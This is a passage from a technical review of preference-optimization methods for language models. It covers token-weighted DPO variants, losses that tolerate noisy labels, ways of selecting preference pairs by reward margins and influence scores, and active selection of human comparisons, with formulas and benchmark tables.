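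$$h^{a}_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t \,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Setting every $a_t$ to 1 gives standard DPO. Good weights are hard to find because annotators judged whole responses rather than individual tokens. TIS-DPO (2025) estimates them by comparing each token's probability under two contrasting models, which the developer has to obtain by prompting or separate training.

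In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the token weights from the model being trained. Their method, AttentionPO, starts by prompting the starting model to answer with a single letter indicating which of the two responses is better. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when they produce a new one. The researchers measure how much attention goes from that letter to each token of the two responses, then repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results. Each token's weight is $a_t = n A_t$, where $A_t$ is its share of the attention within its response and $n$ is the number of tokens in that response, so the weights average 1.

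This takes only two extra passes through the model per pair. It is less certain whether attention shows what made a response better. The researchers had to reset the weight of the first token, which drew about 8 to 13% of the attention regardless of what the token was. In the lightly tuned model, "Yes", "No", "True" and "False" were among the most heavily weighted tokens. These words sometimes determine whether an answer is right, but a model that has just been asked for a verdict might attend to them for other reasons.

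Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, measure directly whether penalising a token would do harm. For each token of the rejected response they compute the gradient $g_t$, the change in parameters that would make the token more likely. They compare it with the corresponding gradient for the chosen response, $g_{\mathrm{pair}}$, and with the average gradient over all chosen responses in the dataset, $g_{\mathrm{all}}$:

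$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\mathrm{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\mathrm{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad a_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way. In that case, making the rejected token less likely would also make good text less likely, so the token gets a small weight. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

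Dividing by the largest score in the response keeps every $a_t$ between 0.27 and 0.73, so GAW-PO penalises every rejected token less than DPO does. This weaker overall penalty might explain the benefit, but random and uniform weights with the same average both did worse than the gradient-based ones. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, even though the researchers used a small set of add-on parameters instead of the full model. Later runs on the same pairs can reuse the weights.

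### Limiting the pull of wrong labels

DPO gives its largest weights to pairs whose labels contradict the policy, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. Two simple remedies assume that each label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss of a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ for its loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, mixes the two. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives its loss as

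$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced, subtracts the reversed loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Differentiating both shows what they do to the weight of a pair. In cDPO it becomes $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, and in rDPO it becomes $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The two methods therefore move the weight in opposite directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

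| Margin | DPO weight | cDPO weight | rDPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| +3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

cDPO stops widening the margin once the modelled probability of the label reaches $1-\varepsilon$, here 0.9, and beyond that point it pulls the margin back. This keeps the model from becoming certain about any one label. rDPO pushes harder on every pair, because the correctly labelled pairs have to make up for the mislabelled ones that push the other way. Averaged over random label errors, its gradient is exactly the one that DPO would have with perfect labels. But it also pushes harder on each mislabelled pair, so the guarantee holds only as an average over many pairs.

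Both methods need a value for $\varepsilon$, and estimates vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 20 to 40% for common datasets. In rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ adds 0.33 to every weight, but $\varepsilon = 0.4$ adds 2, which is much larger than the differences between pairs.

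Other methods try to identify the doubtful pairs. Dr. DPO gives each pair its own weight. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), it reached a preference accuracy of 58.8% when 40% of the labels were reversed, compared with 55.3% for cDPO. However, it already led by 2.7 points with no labels reversed, so little of the 3.5-point lead reflects resistance to noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) penalises the model for being confident about pairs where the preference is weak. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns the weighting function during training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a robust loss to find likely errors, which a developer can remove.

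wDPO, from 2026, borrows the statistical technique of Winsorising, which pulls extreme values in to a cutoff so that outliers cannot dominate a result. Applied to preference pairs, it limits the influence of the few that are most at odds with the rest. The revised version, now called *CompassDPO* (2026), uses the implicit reward margin during training to control the effect of unreliable comparisons. Zhu and colleagues list wDPO among the methods they compared, but their main results give no score for it.

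PORT, their own method, works on tokens. It ranks all the tokens in a training batch by probability and compares the percentile of the rejected response's $t$-th token, $F_{l,t}$, with that of the chosen response's $t$-th token, $F_{w,t}$:

$$a_t = \gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big), \qquad \gamma = 1.5,\ \rho = 0.3$$

If the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one, PORT lowers the weight at that position because the label may be wrong. This signal is crude because the $t$-th tokens of two different responses may be unrelated. The percentile gap had a correlation of only 0.45 with the theoretical quantity it stands in for.

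Percentiles lie between 0 and 1, so PORT's constants keep every weight between 1.11 and 2.02. PORT therefore acts partly like DPO with $\beta$ raised by about half, but the main comparison doesn't include a DPO run with that setting. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO had a win rate of 56.8% and PORT had 67.6%. $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training and also filters out outlying pairs, reached 63.2%. A change in $\beta$ may therefore explain part of PORT's lead, although $\beta$-DPO's gain could also come from the filtering.

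Any method that gives less weight to surprising labels risks discounting the pairs the model could learn most from. Zhu and colleagues' own analysis shows that when errors are random, lowering the weight of suspect pairs early in training removes more good signal than noise, and helps only once the model can separate most correctly labelled pairs. In a small test with 128 pairs, PORT learned fastest from those where the starting model already gave the chosen response a higher probability. A separate reward model agreed with 83% of those labels and only 59% of the others, so the labels learned fastest were probably more reliable, but the model also had the least to learn from them.

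Most of these experiments create noise by reversing labels at random, but human errors are more common when two responses are close in quality. Zhu and colleagues also tested this kind of noise at a 40% level on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PORT beat DPO by 9.0 points, compared with 12.5 under random reversals. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested errors that consistently favour the shorter response, and reported that giving less weight to pairs with fragile margins beat methods designed for noise. None of these methods helps when annotators simply disagree, because neither label is wrong.

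### How well the gains hold up

The table compares each main method with DPO on the same pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates.

| Study and method | Starting model | Preference pairs | Measure and judge | DPO | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, WPO | Mistral-7B, lightly tuned | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo | 28.2 | 33.8 |
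| Huang and colleagues, AttentionPO | Llama-3-8B, lightly tuned | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini | 22.9 | 21.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, AttentionPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues, GAW-PO | OLMo 3 7B, lightly tuned | 209,000 from the OLMo 3 project | Average of 11 tests with checkable answers | 41.0 | 42.0 |
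| Zhu and colleagues, PORT | Llama-2-7B | AlpacaFarm, 30% of labels reversed | Win rate, a GPT model | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, PORT | Qwen3-4B | AlpacaFarm, 30% of labels reversed | Win rate, a GPT model | 46.3 | 53.6 |

An untuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Dutulescu and colleagues found a one-point gain over DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but they also report that DPO did best at about 0.02. Their method still averaged 47.8 at $\beta = 0.002$, higher than DPO at any setting, while DPO lost nearly all its performance at that value. The practical benefit of the token weights may therefore be that they allow a much lower $\beta$, since lowering it added almost six points and the weights alone added only one.

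The choice of loss can matter as much as the weights. Zhou and colleagues also tested IPO, a relative of DPO that targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. IPO without reweighting scored 25.0% on the Mistral model, slightly more than WPO's 24.4%. Adding WPO's weights raised IPO's score to 29.4%, so the weights also helped a stronger baseline.

Some token-level methods have shown little or no advantage over DPO when other teams tested them. TI-DPO, which weights tokens partly by the size of their gradients, scored 35.4% in Huang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, well below DPO. The team used DPO settings tuned in an earlier search but had no such search for TI-DPO, which may explain part of the gap. In Dutulescu and colleagues' tests, TI-DPO was level with DPO, and TIS-DPO was 0.3 points ahead.

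The advantage of reweighting over DPO sometimes depends on the judge or the benchmark. WPO kept its advantage when an older GPT-4 compared responses side by side on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. That judge preferred WPO to DPO 60% of the time for Mistral and 58% for Llama-3, but when it scored each response separately, the averages were almost identical. AttentionPO's results changed with the benchmark even though the judge stayed the same. On the lightly tuned model, it lost to DPO on AlpacaEval but won by 11 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won by 12 points on AlpacaEval but lost by 2 on Arena-Hard. PORT beat DPO on every measure, including a reward model's scores and an automatic check for unsafe responses. But on Qwen3-4B, its win rate was no better than that of SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on at each step.

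GAW-PO's results are free of the biases of model judges because the tests have right answers. But two of the eleven tests, one of reasoning and one of coding, account for nearly three quarters of the average gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below both DPO's 33.3 and the starting model's 31.5.

These comparisons hold the number of pairs fixed, so they do not measure how many human choices reweighting saves. To measure that, researchers would have to train DPO on progressively larger sets of human-labelled pairs until it matched the reweighted model. For a developer with a fixed set of pairs, the easiest first step is to try several values of $\beta$. WPO is a reasonable next step when the responses came from other models, since its weights use only probabilities that training already computes.

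## Which preference pairs are worth keeping?

A developer can train on only some of the pairs in a labelled dataset, which amounts to reweighting with every weight set to 1 or 0. The developer has already paid for the labels, so selection saves training time but not annotation costs. It can still produce a better model if the dropped pairs were mislabelled or uninformative, and it gives some idea of which pairs are worth collecting in future.

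Papers on selection usually report that a small subset beat the full dataset, but a random subset can do this too. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. Its win rate was 36.8% after training on all the pairs and 46.5% after training on 2,000 random ones. A selection method therefore has to beat a random subset of the same size, trained in the same way.

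### Two margins that rank pairs differently

Most selection scores are based on either the external reward gap or the implicit reward margin. The external reward gap is a separate reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The implicit reward margin is calculated from a DPO-trained model and its reference model. Both are positive when the chosen response scores higher, near zero when the two responses score about the same, and negative when the rejected response scores higher.

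The implicit margin is 0 for every pair until training begins, so researchers have had to take it from another model or a partly trained one, or redefine it.

The four pairs below, with invented numbers, show how far the rankings can differ.

| Pair | External gap | Implicit margin | Likely explanation | Rank, largest external gap first | Rank, smallest implicit margin first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
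| A | 4.0 | 3.5 | Clear preference, already learned | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | Clear preference, not yet learned | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | Near tie | 3 | 2 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.5 | Wrong label, or a hard lesson | 4 | 1 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Researchers have combined the two numbers in at least two ways. Deng and colleagues turn each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability that the label is right, then multiply the evidence together:

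$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The clip function replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. The developer chooses both limits. With $L=-5$ and $U=5$, pair B gets probabilities of 0.80 and 0.52, which combine to 0.81. The combined probability is 0.98 for pair A, 0.54 for C and 0.13 for D. The formula assumes that the two scoring models make independent errors.

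Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract one margin from the other instead:

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |m|$$

They reason that a perfectly trained DPO model would have an implicit margin equal to the external gap, so the difference between the two measures how much the model still has to learn from the pair. Pair B now ranks first at 2.8, followed by A at 0.5, C at 0.2 and D at −0.5. A developer who could keep only one pair would keep A, B or D, depending on which score they used.

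The absolute values in $M_{AP}$ guard against wrong labels. In one pair from the paper's data, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the other, while the language model's own margin was −5.5. Plain subtraction gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the mislabelled pair would look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

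### How common are doubtful labels?

Whether to keep pairs like D depends on how often such labels are wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair. In the first four datasets, the chosen response had the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

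When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may still be right, since reward models also make mistakes. In HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero, so many of the disputed pairs are probably near ties. Dropping every disputed pair makes the dataset agree with the reward model. If people supplied the labels, this may discard the human choices that the reward model failed to learn.

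The team built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They first kept only pairs in which the prompt was well written and the chosen response scored fairly high and above the rejected one. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original sets. A Llama model trained on these pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO. The team then added back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 instruction-following pairs, some with weaker prompts, and the average rose to 56.0. A Qwen model averaged 59.6 with TuluDPO, 60.5 with the first mixture and 62.1 with the final one.

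For the Llama model, about nine tenths of the gain over TuluDPO came after the team relaxed the filter. The final mixture did best on all eight models they tried, in tests that don't depend on a model judge. However, the main comparison is with whole datasets, not with 190,000 random pairs from the same five sources, so some of the gain may come simply from mixing sources, especially for code.

### Large margins or small ones?

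Deng and colleagues favour preference pairs with large margins because label noise reverses close pairs far more often than clear ones. Label noise also pulls the learned scores towards zero, and choosing clear pairs counteracts this.

They took the external gap from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the implicit margin, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, then used it to score the rest. The table shows the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of a Llama model of the same size after training on different subsets of 2,000 pairs.

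| Training pairs | Reddit summaries (rated by people) | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness (labelled by people) | UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
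| Largest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Neither the implicit nor the external margin is reliable alone. Selecting pairs with large implicit margins did worse than random selection on the summaries, and selecting pairs with large external margins did slightly worse on Anthropic's data. Selecting by the combined score beat random selection on all three datasets. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins badly damaged the model every time, although the training loss fell as quickly as it did on the pairs with the most positive ones.

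Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping pairs with small implicit margins, because DPO gives such pairs larger weights and a model should therefore learn more from pairs that are difficult for the scoring model. They computed the margins with an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through several rounds of DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and used them to train different models.

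This argument covers only margins of zero or more, and Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable. But their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so the most negative come first. If the scoring model gives the rejected response a higher score in more than 10% of pairs, the whole subset will consist of such pairs. The 20 to 30% disagreement in the audit makes this quite likely. The method may therefore select mostly pairs like D and few real near ties like C.

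The next table compares the main choices in the three studies. The last column gives the percentage-point gain in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 over a random subset of equal size. All three studies used UltraFeedback prompts, and the win rates come from model judges.

| Study | Model behind the implicit margin | Pairs kept | Share kept | Source of labels | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
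| Deng and colleagues | A 3B model trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset | Large external gap and large implicit margin | 10% | GPT-4 | 7.2 and 7.3 (two Llama-3-8B models) |
| Huang and colleagues | The model about to be trained | Large external gap, implicit margin near zero | 40% | A reward model | 2.5 (Llama-3-8B) and 6.2 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Qi and colleagues | An 8B model that others had already aligned | Smallest implicit margin, negative ones first | 10% | GPT-4 | 0.9 (Tülu-3-8B) |

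In the second row, "implicit margin" has a different meaning: how much likelier one response is than the other under the untrained model, measured per token and without a reference model. A value near zero means the model does not yet separate the two responses. Huang and colleagues look for pairs with a margin near zero and a large external gap, so they also want clear preferences. Their results conflict with those of Deng and colleagues only over pairs like A, which the model may already have learned.

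Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used a separate model to compute signed DPO margins and kept about 10% of UltraFeedback, but one group recommends keeping the pairs with the highest margins and the other recommends keeping those with the lowest. Differences between their scoring models may explain part of the disagreement. A model trained on a sample of the same dataset gives very negative margins to pairs that contradict the dataset's usual pattern, and many of those pairs are probably errors. If the scoring model was aligned on other data, a negative margin may only mean that this dataset rewards something different, which the model being trained could usefully learn. None of these studies tested both rankings with both scoring models.

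The evidence is better for large margins. Negative pairs did damage in all three datasets. The gains over random selection are several times as large as those of Qi and colleagues, which were between 0.9 and 1.3 points on each of four datasets, including SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences.

The selected subsets worked better for training reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response, was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with random subsets. But training on the full dataset was still more accurate for three of the four datasets. On the Skywork dataset, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4% with the selected subset, slightly below the 63.4% with a random subset.

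### The quality of the chosen response

A large gap between the chosen and rejected responses can arise because the chosen one is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. Pan and colleagues began by separating these two causes in theory.

For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often response $y$ appears as the chosen response and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. Assume that the two are drawn independently. Response $a$ then beats $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a \mid x)\,\pi_l(b \mid x)$, and $b$ beats $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b \mid x)\,\pi_l(a \mid x)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted preferences match these frequencies, which requires a margin of

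$$\log\frac{\pi_w(a \mid x)}{\pi_l(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b \mid x)}{\pi_l(b \mid x)}$$

Setting this equal to the implicit reward margin gives the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses, so the trained model can only be as good as those responses. Making a rejected response worse changes little if the chosen responses were already unlike it.

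If a response is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, the formula multiplies its relative probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Real training stops far short of that, so the result is best read as showing only the direction of DPO's effect. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because whether a response is chosen depends on which response it was compared with.

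Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers. When the rejected response was always the worst, moving the chosen response from the second-worst tier to the best raised a Tülu-3-8B model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, moving the rejected response from the second-best tier to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

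They also held the chosen responses fixed and changed only the size of the gap. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another set added 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Each comparison used the same prompts and the same number of pairs, so dataset size can't explain the differences. However, quality here means a reward model's score, and the effect was much weaker outside AlpacaEval. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy went from 79.3% to 78.6%, then 79.5%, then 80.4% as the chosen responses improved. On a second, smaller prompt set, every version of DPO made the model worse at following precise instructions.

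This probably explains some of the success of external gaps, because pairs with a large gap often have a good chosen response. It also suggests checking the chosen response's score before looking at any margin, since a model learns little from a clear preference between two bad answers.

### Useful differences and irrelevant ones

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone, layout or the use of emojis, and DPO teaches the model those differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose dividing the useful difference by the total difference. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

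$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the external reward gap and $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. The last term, $p_\Delta$, is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses.

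Suppose two pairs both have a reward gap of 1, so the numerator is 0.23 for each. If the first has an edit distance of 50 and a log-probability difference of 20, it scores 0.0033. If the second has an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 150, it scores 0.00035, about a ninth as much. Long responses usually have larger edit distances, so pairs of short responses tend to score higher.

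Huang and Goyal trained small Llama and Gemma models on datasets from different sources and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the resulting gain on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, higher than the 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Some of that correlation may reflect which model wrote the responses, since datasets with responses from the model being trained tended to have the highest scores.

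The researchers also tested DCRM more directly by choosing new pairs from the same pool of responses. The usual method pairs the response with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.8% to 24.8%, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but made no difference for Llama-2-7B (22.4% with both methods). Both methods used the same number of prompts, so the comparison is fair, but the gain is modest. When the researchers ignored the reward gap and just picked similar responses, Llama-2-7B's win rate fell to 14.8%, so similarity helps only when one response is clearly better.

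A reward model labelled all these pairs. A developer using human data can't re-pair responses freely, because people have compared only some of the possible pairs. The score could still rank existing human-labelled pairs, but Huang and Goyal didn't test that use.

### Influence on held-out loss

All the scores so far are indirect signs of a pair's value. A more direct measure is whether training on a pair lowers the loss on other, unseen pairs. Training one model with each pair and another without it would show this, but would take far too much compute. An influence score instead estimates the effect from gradients.

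Suppose the model takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a pair $d$, so its parameters change from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(d)$, where $\ell(d)$ is the pair's DPO loss. To a first approximation, the average loss on a validation set becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}},\, \nabla \ell(d)\rangle$$

The dot product in angle brackets is the influence score. Learning a pair reduces the validation loss if its score is positive and increases it if the score is negative. The full version of the method also accounts for the curvature of the loss, which researchers usually ignore for large models.

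Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models and divided them into thirds by score. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on separate test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first, but then the model overfitted, and its margins kept growing on some pairs while shrinking on many others. The middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers suggest that the validation labels are noisy, so a pair that fits them extremely well is not necessarily a good one.

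Exact scores are slow to compute, so the method uses two substitutes. One is the pair's implicit reward margin under a model trained for one epoch. The other is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. The method keeps only pairs in the middle range of both.

With 64% of the training pairs, this method raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.1-8B over its untuned version to 87.1%, compared with 75.9% for a random subset of equal size and 78.4% for all the data. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.5%, 64.1% and 63.9%. Unlike the random subset, the selected one also benefited from a validation set with a quarter as many labelled pairs as the training set. Even with up to 40% of the validation labels reversed, the selected pairs still beat the full dataset in many cases.

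Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. Their selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, and choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama (81.1%) but not Qwen (63.8%). The claim is probably right but easy to overstate. Selection by an ordinary reward model, which uses no information about the model being trained, reached 83.8% for Llama and 69.4% for Qwen, about 70% of the gain over random selection in both cases.

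Results from other papers also show that useful pairs transfer between models. Deng and colleagues used their 3-billion-parameter Llama scorer to choose pairs for Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and both models beat the versions trained on all the data by 6 to 8 points. The gain for Qwen-2.5-14B was only 0.2 points. Qi and colleagues computed margins with models from three families, and the resulting reward models differed in accuracy by only about one point.

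### What scoring costs

Zhang and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one GPU to compute exact influence scores for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, while the two substitutes took 5 minutes. But the 5 minutes don't include the training that the substitutes require, which is one epoch on the full training set and another on the validation set for the second model. Two more epochs on 64% of the pairs then follow. The whole procedure therefore takes more computation than training on all the pairs for two epochs, so a developer would choose it only for the better model.

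Qi and colleagues' full procedure, including scoring, took 83 minutes on the Skywork dataset, compared with 126 for DPO on all the data. They did not need to train a scoring model because a suitable one already existed. Training on a random 10% of the data would have been faster still, since it needs no scoring.

Deng and colleagues had to train a small model on 2,000 pairs and then run it, its reference model and an 8-billion-parameter reward model over the whole dataset. A developer can reuse those scores for several target models. Djuhera and colleagues rated every prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes more computation, but they published the ratings for others to use.

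These costs are small compared with the price of human labels. Keeping 10% of 60,000 human-labelled pairs means discarding 54,000 labels, which cost at least 54,000 dollars at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. It would be better to identify the useful pairs before anyone labels them, and some of these scores could do that. For example, $M_{AP}$ depends only on the sizes of the two margins, so a developer can compute it without knowing which response people prefer.

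## Does choosing which comparisons to ask about save human labels?

Active selection means choosing the useful comparisons before anyone labels them, so that nobody pays to label the rest. In simulations it has cut the number of labels needed severalfold, but mostly when combined with online training, and the contribution of the selection itself is much less clear. An early test on real human choices found no benefit over picking pairs at random.

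### How active selection works

For each prompt, the current model writes several responses. A reward model estimates which response would win each possible comparison, and how reliable that estimate is. The developer then asks for a label only on the pair from which the reward model should learn the most, updates the reward model and repeats the process.

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that people really are split between two responses, or that the reward model has not yet learned which one they prefer. More labels help only in the second case. To separate the two, researchers usually train an ensemble, a set of reward models that fit the same choices but start from different random weights. Where the members disagree, the data has not settled the question. Suppose five members give these probabilities (invented for illustration) that the first response wins:

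| Pair | Five estimates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: near tie | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| B: disputed winner | 0.90, 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C: agreed winner, disputed strength | 0.60, 0.99, 0.75, 0.95, 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

If a single reward model predicted 0.50 for both A and B, its predictions would not distinguish them. Labeling the pairs with the highest variance first would give the order B, C, A.

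*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that this order is wrong if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. All five members already agree on the winner of C, so another label for C would only refine the estimate of how strong the preference is, while the winner of A is still uncertain. The paper's method therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair's score difference by the size of that difference, which favours near ties.

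Near ties probably matter less for training a language model, because picking the wrong one of two almost equal responses does little harm. They also take more labels to settle. By a rough binomial calculation, establishing the majority with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 independent labels if 55% of people prefer one response, but only about six if 90% do.

### The tenfold saving in Google DeepMind's experiment

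Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They took 202,000 prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, science and other topics. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final win rates. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
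2. An ensemble of 100 reward estimates predicts the outcome of every pair, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the ensemble.
3. A simulated annotator chooses between the two responses.
4. The 64 choices update the reward model, which then trains the policy.

Running 100 separate 9-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much computation, so the ensemble members share one large network with small networks on top. One small network gives the main estimate, and each member adds two of its own, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the choices. The fixed random networks make the members' estimates differ by default, and the learning networks can cancel out those differences only where there is data. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

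In the paper's example of what the rule selects, the prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

The policy also learns from responses that nobody compared. Besides the labelled pair, it trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and on the two best and two worst responses to another 64 prompts for which the algorithm requests no choices at all. For each ordered pair, the main part of the policy update is

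$$\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ beats $y'$. A further term holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. The small positive constant $\epsilon$, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, prevents a collapse. Without it, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the fall, but gave a worse final model.

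The paper does not explain why the nudge works, but one possible reason is that it counteracts the tendency of difference-based methods to make both responses less likely. If $p$ is 0.7, the better response gets a push of +0.2, and the worse one gets a push of −0.2 when the pair appears in reverse order. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ (an invented value), these become +0.22 and −0.18, so the net effect is to make the model's own responses slightly more likely.

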